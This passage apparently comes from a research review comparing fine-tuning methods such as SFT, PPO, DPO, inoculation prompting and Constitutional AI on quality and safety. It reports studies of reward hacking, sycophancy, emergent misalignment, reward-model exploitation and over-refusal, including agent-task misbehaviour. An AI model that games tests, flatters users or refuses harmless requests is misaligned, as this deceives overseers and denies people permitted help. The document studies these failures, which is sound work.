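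Losing variety may not matter to someone who wants a summary of a post, but it does to someone who wants ten ideas for a story. Instruction following would have been a better test of this, though the RLHF and SFT models showed no meaningful difference in variety on that task. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which were designed for short texts, failed to detect one. Results also depend on which kind of variety a study measures. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affect variety in a model's next-token predictions differently from variety in its finished outputs.

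Kirk and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1 and found that a larger β gave less variety for a given post, and generally worse summaries too. In theory, a larger β should have given more variety, because it moves the ideal RLHF policy back towards the reference model, which in this case was the more varied SFT model. They do not explain the discrepancy. The runs probably ended far from the ideal policy, in which case a developer cannot rely on raising β to restore variety.

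### DPO against PPO

Most comparisons of DPO and PPO date from 2023 and 2024, when open models were much weaker, and their results conflict. Türkoğlu notes that in the paper that introduced DPO, GPT-4 judged DPO's Reddit summaries better than the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The models had at most six billion parameters. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO in all their tests, which ranged from dialogue to competitive programming.

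A difference in tuning could explain much of this. PPO has many settings that affect its results. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of examples per update from 64 to 512, the pass rate on a set of programming problems rose by about 10%. A researcher who ran PPO with poor settings could easily conclude that DPO was better. The way outputs were judged also differed. In programming, PPO could learn from running the new programs it wrote against tests, while DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs. PPO's advantage there may be due as much to the quality of the reward as to the algorithm.

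Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, did the most to separate these factors. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, a supervised fine-tune of Llama 2, and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. They first trained the model with DPO on each of 14 preference data sets. The average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training, so some of the data sets made the model worse. They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the data sets, training PPO's reward model on the same comparisons that DPO used and running PPO on the prompts from those comparisons.

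| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in every row of the table, by 0.7 points on average and at most 1.2. Changing the data moved the score by up to 6.3 points with either algorithm. *RLHF roundup*, a post in a co-author's newsletter, Interconnects, concluded more generally that variants of the algorithm normally differ less than popular data sets do. In later theoretical work, Gopalan and colleagues found that DPO can become highly sensitive to which comparisons the data contain, but in this table it is no more sensitive than PPO.

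The differences on individual skills were larger than the average difference. Models trained with PPO scored 2.9 points higher on programming and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. They were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on a maths problem, which may explain their better reasoning scores. Their average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from one data set, Chatbot Arena.

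"Data" is also a broad label here, since the 14 sets differ in their prompts, answers and judges. UltraFeedback allows a narrower comparison because it comes with two sets of verdicts on the same answers. Verdicts based on a single overall score gave 60.3, while those that averaged separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness gave 61.0. After further tests on parts of UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues concluded that the quality of the verdicts matters more than the quality of the answers being compared. Quantity seemed to matter little, since the 9,270 comparisons in HelpSteer, a human-rated set, did as well as the 158,530 in HH-RLHF. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues likewise found in *Insights into Alignment* that DPO and its variants often came close to their best performance with a small part of the training data.

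Ivison and colleagues then replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, which nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16, from 5.8 points to 10.3, on the tests that require long answers. But PPO training against the larger model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the benefit was in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A reward model's accuracy on a standard test was also a poor predictor of the quality of the policy trained against it. The reward model that scored highest, at 79.8, produced a slightly worse policy than one that scored 61.0.

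In theory, either RLHF or DPO can perform better, depending on whether the policy or the reward model is weaker. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, showed that an online version of DPO, which trains on fresh answers, can beat both. They also constructed a case where only a few features of an answer affect its quality, and showed that RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn what raters want in that case.

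### About 240 runs on shared code

Li updated the comparison in 2026 by training Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. IPO, KTO and SimPO are variants of DPO, and SimPO differs most because it has no reference model. The reinforcement learning method, SGRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average.

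| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | not run |

The ranking of the offline methods almost reverses between the two sizes. To save memory, the 7-billion-parameter runs trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, while the smaller models were trained in full. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li ran three of the methods both ways at 3 billion parameters. LoRA made little difference there, so model size is the more likely explanation.

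Much of the reversal seems to come from how models present their answers. The figures above count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. When Li used a looser rule for finding the answer in the text, SFT's score at 7 billion parameters rose by 3.9 points and SimPO's fell by 4.9. Both then scored 80 to 81%, and the gap between them shrank from 9.4 points to less than one. The 7-billion-parameter ranking is also based on effectively one run per method. A bug had fed the training examples in the same order every time, so repeated runs gave the same results, and Li repeated only the smaller models' runs after fixing it.

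Li found no alternative that significantly beat plain DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but the experiment could have missed real improvements. Because Li compared 19 alternatives, the threshold for significance was strict (p < 0.0026), and five runs per method can reliably detect only large differences. ORPO averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but missed the threshold with p = 0.013. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes results by about one percentage point, which is hard to reconcile with averages that range from 38.2% to 53.9%. The results suggest that at least one variant can do much worse than DPO, but don't establish that any does better.

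The differences were also largely confined to problems like those used in training. At 1.5 billion parameters, scores for five of the methods, including SGRPO, spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. On three general tests of science knowledge and common sense, the trained models scored within 0.47 points of each other and hardly differed from the starting model.

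This experiment does not rule out wider effects from the choice of method. All the models came from one family, had already been instruction-tuned, and were then trained briefly on mathematics at a low learning rate. The general tests are multiple-choice, so they could not measure changes in tone, flattery or variety. SFT learned from the data set's own solutions, while DPO learned from pairs of answers that the model had written, so even this comparison varied the data as well as the objective.

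Li's results at 1.5 billion parameters seem to contradict earlier experiments, in which preference training regularly beat SFT. One plausible reason is that the tasks differ. GSM8K supplies a correct solution to every problem, and imitating correct solutions is a good way to learn school arithmetic. Reddit posts have no single correct summary, and the human-written summaries in the data vary in quality, so preference judgments can add more useful information.

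### Which methods preserve old abilities

Fine-tuning a model for one task can damage its performance on others, and several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does less of this damage than SFT. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks whose rules they could change. In one task, the model followed a route through city streets. It gave directions by compass point during training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Before the comparison, the model chose the correct action 80.8% of the time under the changed rule. Reinforcement learning on the original rule raised this to 91.8%, and further SFT cut it to 1.3%. The SFT model had presumably learned to give compass directions regardless of the instructions.

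This is an extreme case, because all the examples shared a habit that lowered test scores. Reinforcement learning also needed SFT first, because the untuned model followed instructions too poorly to earn rewards.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed an explanation in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and compared versions that had learned the new task equally well. Those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their older abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task. At a given divergence, the amount of forgetting depended little on the training method.

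The Great Wall example shows why the methods might differ in this way. A model can stop agreeing with the false belief by giving any mixture of the two corrections. If a checker rewards both equally, reinforcement learning keeps them in their original ratio of five to three, and the KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. If a developer instead uses SFT on only tactful corrections, the ideal model also makes no errors, but its KL divergence is ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20 because it no longer gives the plain correction, even though that correction was not wrong.

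On this account, the source of the answers matters more than the formula. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it already gives, while SFT moves it towards answers from another source. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem where they could calculate the correct answers closest to the model's starting behaviour. The model forgot even less after SFT on those answers than after reinforcement learning.

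The DPO and PPO runs fit this pattern, since PPO trains on the model's own answers and DPO on a fixed set. Tülu 2 scored 45.1 on programming before preference training. DPO lowered this score in three of Ivison and colleagues' five comparisons, once to 39.0, while PPO never lowered it. Qwen's developers also found that DPO improved human preference evaluations but lowered benchmark scores, according to a note quoted in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*.

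InstructGPT is evidence that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. Türkoğlu recounts that PPO lowered its scores on some public language tests. OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, but some remained, including in translation. This is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting but did not eliminate it. The rewards were also different. A checker that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't reward the model for rephrasing a right one. A reward model trained on human preferences also scores tone, length and layout, so it pushes the policy further from its starting point.

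Li's results fit this picture less well. After training on GSM8K, the SFT model lost 0.22 points on the general tests and the SGRPO model gained 0.18, but both changes are too small to mean much. On MATH, SFT came first of the five methods and SGRPO fourth. The training may have been too short to cause enough forgetting to compare. MATH is also a harder version of the same task, whereas Chu and colleagues changed the task's rules.

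### When the reward rises and quality falls

How far training goes can matter as much as the method, because longer training gives a policy more chance to exploit the reward model's errors. Testing this directly would require people to judge answers from every stage of many training runs. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and could check the gold score at any point.

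The proxy score kept rising as they optimised. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Its path followed simple formulas. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gain in gold score is approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where the researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, $a$ reflects how much the proxy gets right, and $b$ reflects how quickly its errors take over.

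This example uses best-of-N with the invented values $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.25. By the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of about 1.8, so $d$ is about 1.35 and the gain is 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.0 when $d$ = 2, which takes about 148 answers. With 22,000 answers, $d$ is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75. The chosen answer's proxy score keeps rising with N, but by this point further selection mostly favours answers that the proxy overrates.

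Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, led to a higher peak gold score. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N for a similar gain, so KL divergence is not a fair scale for comparing the two. In these experiments, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so its effect was much like that of stopping earlier.

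The experiment needs the gold model as its standard of quality, so it cannot detect any bias that the proxy shares with the gold model, such as scoring long or agreeable answers too highly. It measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model it learned from, not how far either departs from what people would want on reflection.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but models trained with it show the same rise and fall in quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues trained models on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the results. As the models moved away from their starting point, their win rates climbed and then dropped, often before training had gone through the data once. This probably happens because nothing in DPO's data corrects the model when probability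 moves to text that no rater has seen, which is also the weakness behind likelihood displacement.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), who propose an alternative to DPO in *Suan*, found the same weakness in newer models. When they trained Llama 3.1 with DPO on a safety data set with β = 0.01, the quality of its answers collapsed. Changing β also did not predictably control how far the model drifted, probably because DPO's β acts only through the answers in the data.

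These curves complicate every comparison of methods. Each method has its own peak, so a comparison at a single stopping point may test one method before its peak and another after it, and a different stopping point could reverse the ranking. The usual ways of choosing when to stop, or which run to keep, don't solve this problem. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, chose the learning rate for their RLHF models by the reward the models received, which keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

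## Experiments comparing methods on safety

Comparisons of safety training need two refusal rates, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. A method has clearly improved a model only if one rate gets better and the other doesn't get worse.

### The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five chat models to refuse harmful requests in Arabic. They tested each version on about 12,000 human-written prompts, a tenth of them harmful. When they used supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone, with no examples of requests the models should answer, three models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two within 30.

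Adding ordinary helpful answers to the training data restored much of the distinction. The team then tried DPO on top of each model's best mixture. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then of harmless ones, for the four models measured directly at every stage.

| Model | Before training | After SFT on a mixture | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2 / 19.4 | 92.3 / 16.5 | 88.1 / 16.3 |
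| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 92.8 / 22.0 | 96.2 / 31.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 92.8 / 22.6 | 86.1 / 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 92.4 / 18.6 | 89.5 / 13.7 |

SFT improved both rates for ALLaM but more than doubled harmless refusals in the other three models. DPO made Llama refuse more harmful and harmless requests, and made the other three refuse fewer of both. It therefore improved one rate and worsened the other in all four models, and a developer who chose DPO based on the Qwen results could see the opposite changes in Llama.

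A lower refusal rate on harmful prompts also overstates the harm. People checked 300 answers and found that 44 of those given to harmful prompts were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

The mixture of data can move a model along this trade-off even when the training objective stays the same. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) fine-tuned a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on a fixed set of refusals and helpful answers, and varied only how much general instruction data they added. With 10% general data, the model refused all 16 harmful test prompts and 11 of 34 harmless ones. With 50%, it refused 14 of the harmful prompts and 2 of the harmless ones. The samples are tiny, but the direction agrees with the Arabic results. A comparison of two methods is therefore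 hard to interpret unless both use the same mixture.

### SFT, reasoning and ORPO from the same base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained each of three base models in three ways: with ordinary SFT, with SFT on examples that included reasoning written by GPT-4o about whether the request was safe, and with ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of 2,000 hostile prompts from the WildJailbreak test that drew a harmful answer, and the second is the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

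| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO beat plain SFT on both measures in all three models, but the gain may not come from the objective alone. The training data also differed, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as fixed. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its data consisted of 11,179 prompts from the safety data set BeaverTails. It was therefore trained on nearly three times as many safety examples, each with a bad answer to avoid, and apparently no ordinary ones.

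The extra safety data could explain why fewer hostile prompts succeeded against the ORPO models. It less obviously explains why these models also over-refused less, since the Arabic and Portuguese results suggest that removing ordinary examples makes a model refuse more. Perhaps many of the preferred answers in BeaverTails are helpful replies rather than refusals. ORPO may also have reduced general ability. On a sample of 200 exam questions, the ORPO models scored lower than the SFT models in all three families. For Llama, the ORPO model scored 28.5% and the SFT model 35.5%.

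The reasoning examples had the most striking effect on over-refusal, which fell from 36.0% to 0.8% in Gemma, while slightly fewer hostile prompts succeeded. The reasoning made little difference to Llama on WildJailbreak, but it cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 34.3% to 6.7% on a second set of 420 hostile prompts, so how well a method appears to work depends heavily on the test.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction after SFT with reasoning. They attribute this to the training objective, but SFT with reasoning uses the same loss function as plain SFT and differs only in the text of the examples. On this measure, changing that text altered the models more than adding a preference term did.

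The smaller differences in the table may be noise. When the team ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched settings, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. Noise of that size could explain a difference of a few points in over-refusal, but not the gap between SFT and ORPO on hostile prompts.

### Safety training that does not take hold

Menezes and colleagues tried to teach refusal with DPO before they turned to SFT. In one attempt, they trained an earlier version of their model on pairs that each matched a good refusal with a harmful answer the model itself had written. After 153 training steps with β = 0.1, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every training pair, with an average margin of 1.03. But it refused none of the 16 new harmful requests they gave it.

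This can happen because the margin measures change since training began, not how likely each answer is now. DPO's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.03 corresponds to a difference of 10.3 in the logarithm, which means that training has made the refusal about 30,000 times more likely relative to the harmful answer. If the harmful answer was originally a million times more likely than the refusal, it would still be more than 30 times more likely after training. The reported accuracy has the same weakness, because it counts a pair as correct if the refusal has gained on the harmful answer, even if the refusal remains far less likely.

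Menezes and colleagues add that the margin covers a whole answer, while the first word or two largely determines whether the model refuses. Training can therefore raise the probability of the rest of a refusal without making the model more likely to start one. They attribute the failure to the small data set and the model's strong tendency to comply. A later attempt with about 28,000 pairs from other sources also failed, so the amount of data was probably not the only problem. SFT on refusals then worked well, and the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

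Refusal learned in one form of a language can also carry over only partly to another. Zbib and colleagues trained models on harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, then tested them on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. SFT raised refusal of harmful prompts in all five models, but three still refused fewer than 55% of them. The automatic judge was less accurate on Arabizi, so the exact rates are uncertain.

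### SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning models

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared methods on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained models with SFT on three public safety data sets, and with reinforcement learning on the prompts from one of them, STAR-1. On both tests below, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Training | DeepSeek 7B: AttaQ | DeepSeek 7B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3 8B: AttaQ | Qwen3 8B: AIR-Bench |
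|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning scored highest in every column, but it beat SFT on the best data set by only 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of SFT data set changed the score by up to 0.39, and training on the SafeChain data set made Qwen3 considerably less safe. Similarly, Ivison and colleagues found that the data mattered more for general quality than the choice between DPO and PPO.

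Even the small lead may not be due to the algorithm. The SFT model imitated STAR-1's answers, while the reinforcement learning model generated its own, which a general-purpose reward model scored. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses, and the evaluation did not test for over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from indiscriminate caution. The accuracy results give some reassurance that safety training did not reduce general ability. On competition mathematics, the DeepSeek model scored 46.3% before safety training, 46.9% after SFT on STAR-1 and 49.5% after reinforcement learning.

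The same data can also make one model much safer and barely affect another. STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of IBM's Granite by only 0.02. DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers in STAR-1, and Jia and colleagues suggest that models derived from DeepSeek-R1 learn from those answers more easily.

### Inoculation prompting

A model often learns a useful skill and a bad habit from the same training data. If a set of programming solutions contains *reward hacks*, programs that pass the test supplied with the problem but don't solve it, a model trained on the set learns to write working syntax but also to cheat. *Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompt but not the solutions. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the training prompt includes an instruction to write code that works only on the supplied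 test. Users' later requests don't include that instruction.

The SFT loss suggests why this counterintuitive method could work. As a made-up example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a particular cheating program when the user asks for a correct one, and an 80% chance when the user asks for a cheat. The loss on the program is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 in the first case and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.2 in the second. Because the loss is already low when the prompt asks for a cheat, training changes the model less and does less to make it cheat in general. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. The method resembles conditional training, but uses a sentence instead of the "bad" marker.

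Tan and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but often still used capitals. The team also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow data, such as insecure code, makes a model express malicious views on unrelated subjects. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant removed most of this wider effect. The model still wrote insecure code, which the instruction did not specifically describe. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned no bad behaviour did not reduce the wider effect.

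The method can also reduce sycophancy. Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which users proposed answers to arithmetic problems and the model praised them. The users were always right, so the model learned to confirm wrong answers as well. It did this less often when the training prompts stated that the user's answer was correct. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In general, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training gave better protection against learning it, although the correlation was only moderate in some tests.

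A model trained with inoculation can still show the unwanted behaviour when asked for it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to follow instructions asking for that behaviour. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, studied this problem in models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Typing the training instruction into models trained with an improved version of ordinary inoculation brought back misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time, in the cases where the test was informative. Africa and Holmes cut the rate to 8% or less by replacing the instruction with a new token that users cannot type and removing that token before deployment.

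Their token did little to reduce sycophancy, however. Qwen endorsed a user's wrong answer 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 27.4% with the token and 17.7% with an English instruction. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides a behaviour rather than deleting it. On two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could recover part of the behaviour.

### How harmless tasks can weaken safety

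Training on harmless material can also make a model easier to misuse. In *Objective Matters* (2026), Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues trained chat models on school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They compared SFT, DPO, ORPO, conditional training, inoculation prompting and SFT with a KL penalty by measuring how often hostile prompts succeeded as training went on.

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the methods differed little. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, they differed more on the mathematics task, where models trained with SFT and DPO became vulnerable fastest. At 800,000 tokens, hostile prompts succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO version of Llama 3.1 8B and 9.3% against the inoculated version. But the inoculated model solved 73.5% of the mathematics problems, while the ORPO model solved 60.0%. Across five models, the results grouped by model early in training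 and began to group by method only at 400,000 tokens.

The paper concludes that the training objective becomes a main cause of vulnerability as training continues, but its averages give this weaker support. On three of the four tasks, all six methods averaged between 10.8% and 12.4% across the training budgets, with margins of error of nearly two points. Because these averages include early results, they would understate differences that appear late in training. Still, on mathematics SFT had the second-lowest average, at 8.5%, and the KL penalty had the highest, at 11.5%, although the paper describes SFT as especially vulnerable and the penalty as protective.

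The paper also prints the DPO loss without its reference model, and gives the KL penalty a sign that would reward the model for moving away from its starting point. These may be misprints, but if the code matches them, the experiment did not test standard DPO or a standard KL penalty. The training data differed too, because DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers as examples to avoid and SFT did not. Comparing ORPO with DPO is therefore fairer than comparing either with SFT, but the missing reference model makes the result hard to interpret.

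Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire on manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. Models trained with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting endorsed more statements expressing these traits after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, while those trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change. Inoculation prompting therefore helped against hostile prompts but not on the questionnaire. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable for all the methods, so the models' behaviour did not worsen in general.

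### From chats to agent tasks

The tests described so far assess what a model writes. An *agent* also acts, for example by editing files or sending messages. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned reward hacking in reinforcement learning and had also become misaligned in other ways. RLHF with chat-style prompts improved their conduct more in chats than in agent tasks. The RLHF reward favoured good conduct, but the prompts covered only one of the settings in which the models had learned to misbehave.

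*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on synthetic records of tool use. The models acted in misaligned ways more often as agents, but their scores on broad measures of misalignment did not rise. A developer who tests only conversations could miss this problem.

Safety training can also last in agent tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. After later training for helpfulness, 84% of the safety gains remained. The researchers had expected most of them to disappear, as they had in studies of chat. This experiment concerns the order of training stages, so it does not contradict Anthropic's finding about moving from chats to agent tasks.

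### What small models can tell us about frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and several trained only a small set of added weights. Frontier models are far larger and go through many more stages of training. Small experiments are most informative about frontier models when they reveal a measurement flaw or a cause that does not depend on size. DPO's training margin measures change from the starting point in a model of any size, so developers should always check what the model writes. Training on refusals alone does not encourage a model of any size to answer harmless requests. However, a large model may be better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, so the over-refusal rates measured in small models are unlikely to apply to it.

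Rankings of methods are much less safe to extrapolate. DPO moved Llama and Qwen models of nearly the same size in opposite directions, and in Li's mathematics experiments the order of several methods reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that the sizes of their effects may not hold for frontier models.

Inoculation prompting has the best evidence of usefulness at larger scales. It worked in models from 2 to 32 billion parameters and in GPT-4.1. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, but its use there is not evidence of how much it helped. Most of the controlled tests used SFT. Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues (2026) in which inoculation prompting gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

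## Experiments that replace human raters with AI judges and written principles

A developer can keep the base model, prompts and objective of RLHF and change only the judge. The objective then can't explain any difference in the trained model's behaviour. Few experiments isolate the judge this way, because developers who replace human raters usually also have an AI write or revise the answers. The early experiments, from 2022 to 2024, used models far weaker than today's, but current methods developed from that work.

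### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without collecting any human judgements about harm. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

The first stage produces examples for SFT. A model trained with RLHF to be helpful, but not cautious, receives a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. In the paper's example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then give the model an instruction, based on one of the principles, to criticise its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking. The researchers collected four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, using a randomly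 chosen principle each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a model judges the answers to harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of these prompts, and another model picks the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. The judging model's probabilities for the two answers become the label, so a close call might count as 60 to 40 instead of an outright win. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

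Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the constitutional model less harmful than models trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm. It was also almost never evasive and explained its objections to harmful requests, whereas the older models often gave a stock refusal. After the first stage of training alone, the model was still more harmful and less helpful than the RLHF model trained to be both helpful and harmless.

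This does not show that AI judges are better than human ones, because the two followed different instructions. The raters who supplied the older harm data judged only harm, which rewarded evasive answers. For the final test, Anthropic told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore penalised evasiveness, which the earlier instructions had encouraged. Feedback from people following the new instructions might have produced an equally good model. The constitutional model also had an advantage because it went through SFT before reinforcement learning and the RLHF models did not.

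With too much training, the constitutional model exploited its reward model. It became harsh with users or added stock reassurance to most answers on sensitive topics, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help and required no new human ratings.

### The same comparisons with AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a better-controlled test of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They took existing human comparisons of summaries and chatbot answers and had PaLM 2, a Google model, judge the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human judgments and another on PaLM 2's. They then used the same algorithm to train copies of a small PaLM 2 model against each reward model, and asked people to judge the outputs.

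| Human judgement of the trained model | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers to harmful prompts judged harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two models directly, so changing the judge made no detectable difference on these tasks. The gain in harmlessness is harder to interpret because raters marked each answer as harmless or harmful, and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

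The judge did not need to be stronger than the model being trained. When a PaLM 2 model of the same size judged the summaries, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. The figure rose to 74% when the small judge scored each new answer directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model.

AI judgements have since become routine. GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback, which gave the best results of the 14 data sets that Ivison and colleagues compared. Lambert describes how AI feedback began as a cheaper source of pairwise preferences and has grown to include rubric-based rewards.

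### What an AI judge inherits

An AI judge may pass on the biases of human raters, since it learned from human text and often from human ratings as well. The ideal formulas do not prevent this. In the Great Wall example, a judge that reproduces the raters' liking for agreement leads to the same policy as the raters do. Lee and colleagues measured the quality of their AI labels by how often they matched human ones, so the labels scored well for reproducing the raters' faults as well as their good judgement. Both RLHF and RLAIF made the models write longer answers than the SFT model.

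AI judges also have biases. PaLM 2's verdict depended partly on which answer came first, especially in smaller versions. Lee and colleagues had it judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. That correction is easier with a model than with a person, who would remember the first reading.

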